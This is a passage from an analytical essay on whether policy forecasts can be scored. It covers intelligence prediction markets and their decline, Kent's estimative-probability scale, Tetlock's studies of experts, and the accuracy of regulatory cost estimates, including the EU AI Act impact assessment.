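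The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. The volunteers' forecasts were weighted and stretched as described above, while the analysts' were combined by a market that apparently had little trading. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an essay by Arb's founders for the Institute for Progress, put the volunteers' advantage in that like-for-like comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market.

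Two further differences are harder to weigh. Goldstein's group picked the winning algorithm after seeing the results, although several other algorithms came within 2% of it. The analysts may also have been forecasting outside their own fields. A commenter on Arb's review gives the example of a specialist in the Horn of Africa betting on the price of the rouble.

The study therefore shows that one way of pooling forecasts beat another. Nobody ran the analysts' forecasts through the volunteers' algorithm, and doing so might have closed much of the gap. The two markets nearly tied, even though only one group had access to secret information. This doesn't show that such information is useless, because little of it may have been relevant to these questions.

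### The classified market against written reports

A second dispute concerns whether the same classified market beat the agencies' written reports. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) posted 99 questions from 41 reports on the market. Five experienced analysts read the reports and estimated the probability they implied for each question. On average, the market's probabilities differed from the outcome by 0.302 and the reports' implied probabilities by 0.416.

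The questions were posted between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out, so the market had later news. If that explained its lead, the lead should have grown with the delay, but it shrank from 0.170 for delays of 10 to 35 days to 0.017 for delays of more than 50 days. Asking the readers to take current events into account reduced the reports' error only to 0.394.

Mandel objected that the readers' opinions had influenced these estimates, and also calculated Brier scores for the readers' own forecasts.

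| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Classified market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' estimate of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own, after reading the report | 0.150 |

Working alone, the readers did about as well as the whole market. After reading the reports, they did slightly better than the market, though the difference could be due to chance. Across the five readers, the accuracy of their own forecasts correlated at 0.98 with the accuracy of their estimates of the reports. Mandel concluded that the study had really compared the market with five analysts outside it.

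Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, answered that two forecasts of the same events are bound to be correlated. Someone who guesses Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies a weather site's forecast will produce two similar lists, because summer is warmer than winter. A better test is whether readers' estimates of a report correlated more strongly with their own opinions than with other readers' opinions. The correlations were 0.43 and 0.26, respectively, and Lehner and Stastny used them to attribute roughly 12% of the variance to bias. They added that they were scoring the reports as readers understood them, and that the writers may never have had a number in mind.

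That answer addresses much of the complaint about bias, but it doesn't explain the first two rows of the table. If single analysts could match the market, pooling many opinions was probably not the main reason the market beat the reports. The reports' wording may explain more of the gap. In 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the readers' estimates of the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more. Still, the reports were useful for more than their forecasts. In 37 cases a reader changed their own forecast in the opposite direction from the report's conclusion, and 32 of those changes made the forecast more accurate. Stastny and Lehner suggest that the readers used the report's analysis of causes.

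### SciCast and technical questions

ACE's questions were mostly about politics, conflict and economics. A sister programme, Forecasting Science and Technology (ForeST), covered subjects closer to AI policy. Its public platform was SciCast, which George Mason University launched in January 2014 to replace an earlier IARPA-funded market on world events. IEEE Spectrum's *Question Authority* linked to SciCast questions on robotics, solar power, drones, smart cars and exascale computers, which can do 10^18 calculations a second. At the launch, SciCast's participants gave a chance of just over 50% that Amazon would use drones for commercial deliveries by the end of 2017, according to George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts on science and technology events and innovations* (2014).

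SciCast was a combinatorial prediction market, where people could bet on links between questions as well as on the questions themselves. Suppose the crowd gives an exascale computer a 60% chance if a new type of chip arrives on time and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If the chip has a 50% chance of arriving on time, the computer's overall probability is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 35%. If good news then raises the chip's chance to 80%, the market raises the computer's probability to 50% without anyone placing a new bet on the computer. A register could link the steps of a policy rationale in the same way, so that a surprise about chip output would immediately change the forecast for training runs.

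The accuracy results are limited. IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Forecasts of Significant Science and Technology Events* reports that SciCast had more than 10,000 participants and 700 questions, and that it beat accuracy benchmarks "by up to 40%". The 40% describes the best comparison, not the typical one, and means little if the benchmark was poor. It also can't be converted into a Brier score to compare with the Canadian division's 0.074. The result suggests that a crowd can improve accuracy on technical questions, but it doesn't show how far anyone should trust a technical forecast.

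SciCast lost its main IARPA funding and closed in 2015. A new sponsor was expected to revive it that autumn, but this hadn't happened by January 2016, according to Wikipedia's *SciCast*. The platform therefore closed well before the deadline of its question about Amazon's drones. A register with questions about 2030 would need funding that lasts longer than a research grant.

Technical questions may also need different forecasters. The forecasting firm Hypermind tracked experts and experienced forecasters on 217 questions about infectious diseases. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* reports that the experienced forecasters did 3% better than the average expert, and that experts with forecasting experience did best. The experts had all volunteered to forecast, so they may have been better at it than most of their colleagues. If AI is similar, a register would benefit from recruiting machine-learning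 researchers and training them to forecast. The training in ACE took less than an hour.

### Short deadlines and few questions about causes

ACE's questions in the first two years stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. Many AI policies depend on what happens over several years. Even within a few months, forecasts were much less accurate in a question's first week than in its last, so the superforecasters' results are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts for five years ahead would be.

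IARPA also needed many questions that it could settle quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Collaborative Intelligence* argues that the organisers made questions easy to write and settle "at the expense of policy relevance". For example, a 2011 question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates over the following weeks. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman caught working illegally in South Korean waters stabbed a coast guard officer to death. That made the answer "yes", and trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, worse than untrained individuals. The outcome was of very little use for judging the risk of a naval clash.

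Few of the tournament questions were about the effects of a policy. Most were plain yes-or-no questions, and the small number that were conditional had the same problem as the adviser's forecasts on chip controls. IARPA later funded a separate programme, FOCUS, on counterfactual forecasting.

Tetlock and colleagues also proposed tournaments in which opposing camps in a policy argument agree in advance on which outcomes should change their minds, and then forecast the same questions. Supporters and critics of chip controls could do this for Chinese chip output or the size of Chinese training runs. If the two sides expected different outcomes, the results would put pressure on whichever side kept losing.

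## The US intelligence prediction market and resistance to track records

The volunteers in IARPA's tournaments agreed to put numbers on their forecasts and have them scored. The agencies that paid for the tournaments have been much less willing to do this with their own analysts' work. People inside US intelligence have proposed it repeatedly since the 1950s, but each time the practice stayed marginal or lapsed.

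### Sherman Kent's table of odds

In March 1951, a US National Intelligence Estimate, an assessment agreed among the country's intelligence agencies, concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the chairman, who had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and found that they had approved the same sentence with odds in mind that ranged from 20% to 80%.

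No attack came, but with meanings that far apart nobody could say how well the estimate had done.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, decided to match words to odds. They first assigned a number to each of 11 phrases, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. On their second attempt, they started from the numbers and kept only five grades.

| Phrase | Probability | Margin, in percentage points |
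|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 |

The scale left out "possible". Analysts were to use that word only for an important event whose odds nobody could estimate, and never with an adjective such as "serious".

Some colleagues pasted the table on their office walls, and others laughed at it. The most determined opponents, whom Kent called "poets", thought that fixed definitions gave language a false precision and that phrases like "may well" conveyed something useful. Their best argument was that a careful writer's precision is wasted if readers treat probability words loosely too. Kent conceded the point ("I am not reconciled; I deplore it"). He also suspected that some writers used vague wording to avoid responsibility for a difficult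 estimate.

Kent's only firm ally, Foster, soon left, and Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary. In *War and Chance*, a review of Jeffrey Friedman's book of the same name, Heard calls Kent's 1964 essay "something of an admission of defeat" after 14 years of campaigning. Wark's survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, was published alongside the essay. It found general agreement on what "probable" and a few equivalents meant but much disagreement about other terms, which suggests that little had changed.

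### Percentages at the Defense Intelligence Agency

In the 1970s, pressure for explicit odds came from the people who read intelligence reports. In 1973 Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, described policymaking as making complicated bets and wanted "estimates of the relevant betting odds" (Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021, *How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future*). Robert Ellsworth, a deputy secretary of defense, complained repeatedly about phrases such as "it is believed".

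*If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) began adding two marks to judgments in some of its reports in January 1976. A percentage gave the probability that the judgment was right, and a letter from A to C gave the analyst's confidence in the sources. The paper's title comes from Samuel Wilson, a general who became the agency's director that year and wondered why his analysts couldn't use percentages if weather forecasters could.

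The agency then surveyed 750 readers and got 128 replies. Most respondents liked the percentages, but few found the letters useful. Because only 17% replied, the results may mainly reflect the views of people who already cared about the subject. In July 1976 the agency dropped the letters and began putting percentages on all the major judgments in one of its regular series, the Defense Intelligence Notices. It continued until at least August 1977, and probably for about two years more.

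Marchio found no document that explains why the practice ended, but he gives most weight to the loss of its sponsors. The White House committee that had pressed for better statements of uncertainty was abolished in 1976, Ellsworth left in January 1977, and Wilson left seven months later. Few others missed the practice. In a study published in April 1977, none of the 97 producers and consumers of intelligence interviewed named the percentages as an example to copy.

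Don Mathis, a DIA analyst, gave Marchio another reason. He said the percentages "did not always work well", partly because some analysts had too little training and partly because the agency did not consistently check whether their judgments had come true. Without consistent checks, analysts could not tell whether events they had given a 70% chance happened seven times in ten, and readers had no evidence that "70%" meant more than "probably".

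### Two prediction markets

The next attempt was the Policy Analysis Market, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a Pentagon research agency, developed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. People would have used it to trade futures on events abroad. In July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced it as betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before trading had opened. The market's accuracy was therefore never tested, but its cancellation shows that a forecasting project can fail because of how it looks to the public, regardless of how well it performs.

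The Intelligence Community Prediction Market opened in 2010 and avoided that trouble. It was the classified market that Goldstein's group compared with the Good Judgment volunteers, and only government employees and contractors with top-secret clearance could join. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that the market used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest.

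Suppose a contract pays 100 points if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date, and currently costs 60. An analyst who puts the chance at 80% expects to gain 20 points by buying, which pushes the price up, while one who puts it at 40% expects to gain by selling, which pushes it down. The price at any moment can therefore be read as the group's probability. People who are often right collect points and can move later prices further, so those with good records have more influence without anyone having to calculate their records.

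About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts on the market, although only several hundred took part regularly. Very little of their forecasting reached policymakers. One person interviewed by Samotin and colleagues estimated that the market's output appeared in 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports while it ran.

IARPA had helped to launch the market as a research project and needed another office to take it over. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the joint estimates that Kent once worked on, accepted the job and then handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that running a permanent service was outside their research mandate, and the funding expired in 2020. Mandel doubts that the market was more accurate than written reports, but that argument seems to have had little to do with its closure. In April 2020 the British government opened its own tournament, Cosmic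 Bazaar, to civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021).

### Why analysts and managers stayed away

*Keeping Score*, a 2021 white paper from the University of Pennsylvania research centre Perry World House, names five obstacles to this kind of forecasting in government: weak incentives, status hierarchies, fear of accountability, bureaucratic politics and a lack of forecasting skill. Samotin and colleagues' 25 interviews with national security professionals show what most of these meant in practice.

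Analysts had no professional reason to use the market, because their managers judged them on finished reports and citing a market price didn't improve a report's standing. One former analyst assumed that the traders were bored colleagues without "an actual job".

A junior analyst's trade also moved the market price as much as a division chief's, which is uncomfortable for people who have spent 20 years building a reputation as the authority on one country.

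A third interviewee suspected that middle managers feared a system that would record their mistakes. Dhami reports the same worry among Canadian analysts, who objected to using numbers partly because someone could easily use them later to grade performance. This fear is reasonable, since a 90% forecast of something that didn't happen looks bad even if the analyst is right nine times in ten overall.

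Bureaucratic politics explains why efforts to find the market an owner failed. "When everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible," one interviewee said. The market served every agency, but no agency had the job of looking after shared tools.

The lack of forecasting skill is probably the easiest of the five to fix. The Good Judgment Project's short training made volunteers more accurate, and the agencies circulated it among their analysts. But training achieves little if an analyst's office has no use for it. Marchio reports that a CIA analyst took a course on statistics and probability in the 1970s and returned to find no support for applying any of it to political analysis.

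Samotin and colleagues also tested five explanations of their own, which overlap with the white paper's list. An interviewee could mention more than one.

| Explanation | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, including analysts' incentives | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
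| Lack of transparency | 8% |

These figures need some care because the researchers inferred the obstacles from answers to their main question, which was how to make a new forecasting project permanent. That question invites answers about offices and budgets. Most interviewees also had some connection to forecasting projects, so analysts who considered such projects worthless were probably underrepresented.

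The low figure for transparency is the most doubtful. A market price comes with no explanation. A minister who sees "62%" can't tell which facts matter, what would change the number, or whether the traders knew something new. One interviewee said readers struggled to interpret probabilities without the logic behind them, but the researchers counted this complaint under a different heading. When they asked what should accompany a crowd's forecast in a report, most answers were about explaining how the platform worked, who had taken part, and what evidence the forecasters had used. An official deciding whether to tighten chip controls would have the same questions about a bare probability that Chinese output will double.

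Many interviewees thought the solution was a senior "champion" who would ask for the forecasts and pay for them. A champion might well start a programme, but relying on one is a poor way to keep it going. DIA's use of percentages faded after its champions, Ellsworth and Wilson, left. A rule would last longer, and 60% of the interviewees supported requiring analysts to mention relevant crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others expected analysts to treat such a rule as a formality.

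Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022), in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, add that some earlier programmes advanced the science of forecasting with no particular user in mind. Better forecasts are also harder to show than a new stealth aircraft, because an office whose probabilities have improved looks the same as before.

### Tetlock's study of political experts

Few advisers outside government keep score of their forecasts either, even though they don't answer to an intelligence bureaucracy. The main evidence on how accurate their forecasts would prove comes from a study that Philip Tetlock began in the 1980s and published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

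Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living, and promised them anonymity. Over almost two decades, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from them. On a typical question, the experts divided 100% among three outcomes: something, such as growth or political freedom, would stay the same, increase, or decrease. Tetlock compared their forecasts with equal odds for each outcome, simple rules that projected the recent past forward, and statistical models.

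On average, the experts were only slightly more accurate than the one-third rule, less accurate than the simple projections, and much less accurate than the models. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own fields than well-informed people from other fields.

Some experts were clearly more accurate than others, though, and their style of thinking predicted accuracy better than their politics or qualifications did. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many things. Foxes combined several explanations and changed their minds more readily, and they were more accurate than hedgehogs, who confidently explained events with a single theory. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own specialities, where they knew enough to argue persuasively for a wrong answer.

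Tetlock also found that the experts most sought after by the media tended to be less accurate and more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. This correlation doesn't show that fame makes people worse at forecasting. Producers and editors may prefer guests who tell one clear story, as hedgehogs do. Either way, a commentator's prominence is no evidence of accuracy and might be weak evidence against it. The study covered politics and economics, and nobody has run one of similar length on technology experts.

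### Hanson: audiences want other things

Audiences that valued accuracy could demand scores and ignore forecasters who refused to provide them. Robin Hanson, an economist who helped design the Policy Analysis Market, thinks most people don't care enough about accuracy to do this. Cato Unbound's *IARPA and Open Testing Methods* summarises his view that predictions are often a way of siding with an ideology or showing authority. Someone who predicts that chip controls will cripple Chinese AI may be telling listeners which side they are on. If so, the listeners get what they wanted at once, whatever happens to Chinese AI three years later.

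Hanson's explanation fits much of the history. Analysts and officials barely used the classified market's prices, and few people missed DIA's percentages. His explanation fits less well with Kissinger's request for odds, or with the DIA readers who said the percentages made them more confident in what they read. Some people who have to act on forecasts do seem to want accuracy, but rarely enough of them to keep a programme running.

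His remedy is to lift the legal bans on gambling and its stigma, because a bet costs the loser money whether or not the audience is paying attention. This gives forecasters a reason to be careful, but it doesn't give audiences a reason to prefer the careful ones. The senators' reaction in 2003 also shows how strongly people can object to bets on war and terrorism, and an official who bet on an outcome they could influence would have a conflict of interest.

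### The case against scoring individual advisers

Some of the resistance to scores is self-protection, but there are also good arguments against grading individual advisers.

Scoring may make advisers timid. The Brier score rewards honesty only if the adviser cares about the average, and managers tend to remember the worst miss. If an adviser believes an event has a 90% chance, forecasting 0.9 gives an expected penalty of 0.09, but a penalty of 0.81 if the event doesn't happen. Forecasting 0.7 raises the expected penalty to 0.13 but lowers the worst case to 0.49. An adviser who fears blame more than a mediocre average will choose 0.7, and the minister will get a less informative forecast. The Canadian analysts' underconfidence is at least consistent with this.

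Advisers who can choose what to forecast have a reason to avoid the uncertain questions on which a government most needs help, because easy questions earn better scores. Giving everyone the same questions removes this problem, but it works only for advisers in the same field, so a government couldn't use it to rank a specialist in chip manufacturing against a specialist in electricity grids.

The most fundamental objection is that advice is useful for more than its predictions. One interviewee in Samotin and colleagues' study said that forecasting tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Another argued that most high-stakes decisions don't depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. That is true of some decisions but not others. If a precaution costs 30 and would prevent a loss of 100, it is worth taking at a 40% chance of the loss but not at 20%. If it costs 5, a government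 should take it at either probability. An adviser who noticed the cheaper precaution would then have done more good than one who refined the probability.

The economist John Cochrane defends hedgehogs on similar grounds in his reply to Gardner and Tetlock at Cato Unbound. He argues that an economy is too complicated to forecast in detail, partly because people react to one another and to economists' theories, so the best guide to policy is a few simple principles about what tends to happen, other things being equal. Such principles can be valuable, but no outcome can refute them, because other things are never equal. Once an adviser uses one to recommend a particular policy, though, the recommendation depends on a prediction about that case, which somebody can write down.

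Forecasting ability may also become a less important reason to employ human advisers. Tetlock told a conference in June 2026 that AI systems might soon match or beat the best human forecasters (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). Ezra Karger, who runs a benchmark comparing the two, argued there that researchers should start from the questions policymakers care about. A government that could get good probabilities from an AI system would still want someone to choose the questions and explain how to use the answers.

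These objections apply mainly to using scores to rank or punish individuals, and are weaker against keeping a record at all. Without a record, an adviser can't discover that events they call 90% likely happen only 70% of the time. Commentators who can't be proved wrong also have little reason to change their minds, as Good Authority's essay on pundits points out. A team's record contains more forecasts than any one member's, so luck distorts it less, and nobody has to defend a bad miss alone.

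### Accountability ping-pong

Critics still judge an agency that refuses to keep score. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), Tetlock and Mellers call the result "accountability ping-pong". Critics blamed US intelligence for failing to connect scattered clues before the attacks of September 2001. Two years later, after the invasion of Iraq, they blamed it for connecting too many and reporting weapons that didn't exist. A missed threat creates pressure to warn more readily, while a false alarm creates pressure to warn less. Neither reaction necessarily makes the agency better at telling real threats from imaginary ones.

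The blame changes how readily the agency raises an alarm but not its discrimination, in the sense used for the Canadian forecasts. Tetlock and Mellers want political opponents to agree in advance on how to measure accuracy, and to keep the probability of an event separate from how bad a miss or a false alarm would be. An agency could then use the agreed measures to test its training and hiring. An agency that had given a surprise attack a 20% chance could also defend itself by pointing to good calibration across hundreds of other forecasts.

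A track record can help analysts who worry about blame. They are already blamed for the one or two events that become scandals, by critics who know how things turned out. A score based on hundreds of forecasts is a fairer test. But it helps only if politicians accept it after a disaster, and a legislator investigating a surprise attack may not care much about calibration. It also does little for rare catastrophes, where there are too few cases to build a record.

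### Adding forecasts to existing methods

More recent proposals would require analysts to change less. One is *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), from the research institute RAND, whose own public forecasting platform has closed. It presents forecasting as a supplement to techniques that analysts already use, such as scenario planning, in which they describe several possible futures, and red teaming, in which a group reasons from an opponent's point of view. Forecasting would add well-defined questions and explicit probabilities.

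For example, a team might write three scenarios for China's chip industry and, for each one, forecast an early sign that should appear within a year if that scenario is under way. The scenarios would provide the reasoning that a market price lacks, and the forecasts would show which scenario was becoming less likely. The specialists would also keep their role, which should make the idea less threatening to people with status to lose.

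The proposal builds on analytic standards that the agencies have had trouble applying. A 2007 directive told analysts to state their level of confidence but didn't define the levels, so agencies used them differently, according to the National Intelligence University. Clear probabilities would help with that, but they wouldn't produce a track record by themselves, as DIA found in the 1970s. The prediction market lapsed because no office was willing to run it, and old forecasts will go unchecked for the same reason unless an agency assigns someone to check them.

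## Regulatory impact assessments and the EU AI Act

Intelligence analysts mostly resisted putting numbers on their forecasts, but regulators have had to do it for decades. Before a US agency or the European Commission adopts a major rule, it writes a regulatory impact assessment, which estimates the rule's costs and benefits. According to Harrington and Morgenstern (2004), economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, policymakers want some assurance "that the cure will not be worse than the disease".

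Regulatory impact assessments are the closest thing governments have to a record of policy forecasts. Officials publish them before the policy takes effect, and most contain figures that could later prove wrong. They fall short of forecast questions because officials seldom attach probabilities to the figures or name a source that will determine the outcome. Without probabilities, nobody can calculate a Brier score, so researchers who grade an assessment measure how far its estimate was from the eventual figure.

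### Predicted and actual costs

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared predictions with later findings for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety. Regulators had overestimated the total cost for 14 of them and underestimated it for three.

In their 1999 working paper of the same title, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson included a rule if a regulator had estimated its cost in advance and someone, usually an independent researcher, had later studied the cost in some detail. The economists consulted more than 50 experts to find such rules. Several experts were sure that a particular rule had cost more or less than predicted, but for some of these rules the economists could find no detailed study. They called an estimate accurate if the later figure fell within the estimate's stated error range or within 25% of the estimate.

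Whether a cost estimate was accurate can depend on which figure the scorer picks. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each, or $20 million in total, to cut their emissions from 100 units a day to 25. The rule turns out to affect 200 factories, which spend $100,000 each to cut their emissions from 50 units a day to 25. The agency predicted the total cost correctly, but its estimate of the cost per factory was twice the actual amount. Its estimate of the cost per unit removed was too low, at about $2,700 instead of $4,000, because the rule removed 5,000 units a day and not 7,500.

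Harrington and colleagues found that the two main US agencies in the sample, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), overestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed about as often as they underestimated it. Total costs tended to be lower than the agencies had estimated because many rules removed less pollution than expected, which reduced both what companies spent and how much the public benefited.

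### Why the estimates were too high

Unforeseen technical change explains many of the overestimates. When the US government estimated the cost of its 1990 limits on sulphur dioxide from power plants, it assumed that exhaust-cleaning equipment would remove 80 to 85% of the sulphur dioxide, but the equipment removed about 95%. Some older plants could also burn a mixture with 40% low-sulphur coal, though analysts had expected a limit of 5%. An agency often has to show that companies have at least one way to comply, so it bases its estimate on equipment that already exists.

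In the 1970s, US officials expected that a proposed limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. After the limit took effect, farmers adapted and had to destroy only three cows.

Low compliance also holds down total costs. Makers of coke, a fuel used in steelmaking, spent far less than predicted on OSHA's 1976 rule because many didn't fully comply. Lead smelters mostly gave workers protective gear instead of installing the engineering controls in OSHA's cost estimate, and lead levels in the plants' air stayed extremely high. Harrington and colleagues note that a rule can have a higher unit cost than predicted but a lower total cost, because companies avoid the expensive part.

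Some errors in cost estimates come from the way agencies write rules. An agency may soften a rule days before adopting it without updating the estimate, or it may deliberately estimate the highest plausible cost. Companies also push estimates upwards. They wrote almost all the detailed comments on EPA's water pollution rules between 1972 and 1978, and the cost estimates rose from one draft to the next. Estimates for public works projects tend to be too low, since the agency and its contractors both want the project to go ahead.

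### The US budget office's review

The Office of Management and Budget's *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations* (2005) checked benefits as well as costs. The office, which reviews major rules for the president, applied the same 25% test to 47 rules that five agencies issued between 1975 and 1996.

| Agencies' estimate | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Not checked |
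|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 18 | 19 | 2 | 8 |
| Costs | 12 | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Ratio of benefits to costs | 11 | 22 | 14 | 0 |

The last row treats unchecked benefits and costs as accurate. Researchers had checked both for 32 rules, and the ratio was too high for 15 of them, too low for nine and accurate for eight.

The benefit estimates were less accurate than they appear in the first row. Twelve of the 18 accurate estimates were for pesticide bans. The office counted these as accurate more or less by definition, because the predicted benefit was the removal of the pesticide. Agencies overestimated the benefits of 19 of the other 27 rules whose benefits were checked.

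The office suggests that organisations tend to produce information that favours their own plans. Harrington and colleagues had rejected a similar suspicion about costs, finding no sign that EPA or OSHA systematically understated them. Both could be right, because companies know their own costs and complain about low estimates, but they may know much less about how many injuries a rule will prevent.

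Even a very large error doesn't always make the decision wrong. The US road safety agency overestimated the benefits of a third brake light by a factor of eight and underestimated its cost by half. The estimated ratio of benefits to cost was therefore 16 times too high, but the light was still well worth its cost.

Neither study gives a reliable error rate for regulation in general. The budget office used whatever rules researchers had already studied, and 15 of its 47 rules also appear in the sample of Harrington and colleagues, so the reviews don't independently confirm each other. The choice of rules also affects the result. The office left out nine of the earlier study's cases because no US federal agency had made the original estimate, and seven of those nine rules had turned out to be better value than predicted.

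The "actual" cost or benefit of a rule is also an estimate, because it depends on what would have happened without the rule. In 2000 OSHA issued a rule on ergonomics and predicted that injuries to muscles and joints would fall from 647,344 to 517,344 after ten years of compliance. Congress overturned the rule before it took effect, but by 2003 the number had fallen to 435,180. These figures suggest that OSHA failed to foresee a large fall that didn't depend on its rule. The budget office also considered them strong evidence that the rule would have done more harm than good, which goes too far because injuries might have fallen further with the rule in place.

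### How often anyone goes back to check

Between 1981 and 2004 the budget office reviewed more than 1,100 major rules. It counted 190 of these as having costs or benefits of over $100 million a year for companies or for state and local governments. As far as the office knew, nobody had later checked what most of them had cost or achieved. The 47 rules in its review were less than a tenth of the major rules from their period.

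No general rule requires US agencies to compare their predictions with results. One law requires them to review regulations that heavily burden small businesses, but the review doesn't have to include that comparison. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) reports that every administration since President Carter's has urged agencies to reassess old rules. These reassessments rarely repeat the cost-benefit analysis, and they mostly haven't become routine.

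Harrington and colleagues point out that agencies have little reason to do this work, since it takes staff time and the results may embarrass them. US intelligence agencies neglected their old forecasts for much the same reasons, though regulators have the advantage of starting with published numbers.

### What the European Commission predicted

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The law bans a few uses of AI and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies that supply these systems must check their training data, keep technical documentation, give users information and make human oversight possible.

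The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021) predicted that meeting these requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 per high-risk system by 2025, and €100 million to €500 million across the EU. Contractors produced the cost estimates in the Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

The contractors estimated how many hours an average company would need for each duty and multiplied the hours by typical wages in the information technology sector. This gave €2,763 for work on data, €4,390 for documentation and €3,627 for information to users, a total of €10,780. The Commission then cut the total by about a third, because companies would do some of this work without a law and would get faster at the rest.

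To get from one system to the whole EU, the Commission used three more numbers:

Total cost = AI investment × compliance cost as a share of investment × share of systems that are high-risk

The impact assessment assumed that an average system costs €170,000 to develop and put compliance at "roughly 4-5%" of that, though its own figures give 3.5 to 4.1%. It took €65 billion as the upper estimate of AI investment in the EU in 2025 and expected no more than 5 to 15% of applications to be high-risk. Multiplying the investment by the high-risk share and a compliance share of 4.5% gives €146 million to €439 million, which fits the Commission's rounded range. Certification by outside bodies, which only some high-risk systems would need, would add about €100 million.

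The investment figure came from one market research firm's projections. A second firm's projections implied about €32 billion for the same year. The two series also differed for 2020, at €10.7 billion and €3.5 billion. A scorer would have to decide whose definition of AI investment to use before settling a forecast for 2025.

The estimate of the high-risk share had even less evidence behind it, because legislators hadn't yet decided which uses would be on the list and there was nothing to count. The Commission reasoned that high-risk uses were meant to be exceptional, so they should be a small minority. The contractors assumed 10%, according to CEPS (2021), the Brussels research institute whose staff worked on the study.

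The €6,000 to €7,000 figure also depends on the Commission's decision to exclude the cost of making a system robust and accurate. The contractors put that cost at €10,733, about as much as the other three duties combined. The Commission excluded it because any competent company would have to make its product work anyway. That is reasonable for many companies, but a company that didn't already do this work would pay up to €21,500 in total.

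### A rival forecast twenty times higher

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation (2021), a think tank, predicted that the law would cost more than €10 billion a year by 2025 and reduce European AI investment by 20%. Tech Monitor reported that the Commission called the findings flawed and objected that most AI systems wouldn't have to comply with the high-risk duties.

The rival figure is at least 20 times the Commission's, mostly because the think tank applied the compliance cost to all AI systems instead of only the high-risk 5 to 15%. That difference accounts for a factor of roughly 7 to 20. If every system had to comply, the Commission's own method would give about €3 billion, so the think tank's cost per euro of investment was only about three times as high. CEPS argued that the think tank had taken the study's upper limit for all AI systems and ignored the work that companies would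 do anyway. CEPS was right that the main duties in the proposal as written didn't apply to all AI.

Ben Mueller, who wrote the rival study, agreed that the dispute depended on the share. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), he also defended his higher cost per system. His figure included the cost of setting up a quality management system, which can be hundreds of thousands of euros. Such a system consists of formal procedures for controlling how a company develops its products. Commission staff replied that including this cost would be misleading because most companies making AI systems already had one. For a start-up without one, though, compliance could cost more than the €170,000 that the Commission assumed for developing the AI system itself.

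A paper published on the website of Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, made a different objection, that the assessment ignored small companies that would give up on AI because of the cost (Voss 2022). The assessment mentions this possibility and acknowledges that support measures wouldn't fully offset the costs for small firms, but it doesn't estimate how many would give up. Its own figures suggest that the burden could be substantial, with the costs for one high-risk system equal to about a tenth of the €69,000 of value that the smallest companies add per year on average.

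### General-purpose models

The assessment sorted AI systems by their use. It noted in passing that most AI systems at the time still followed rules written by programmers. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and companies began to use large language models for many kinds of work. The same model can screen job applicants or write a poem, so it has no single use to classify. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Parliament and the EU's member governments added a chapter on general-purpose models to the Commission's proposal. The final law puts extra duties on providers of the largest models, identified partly by training compute.

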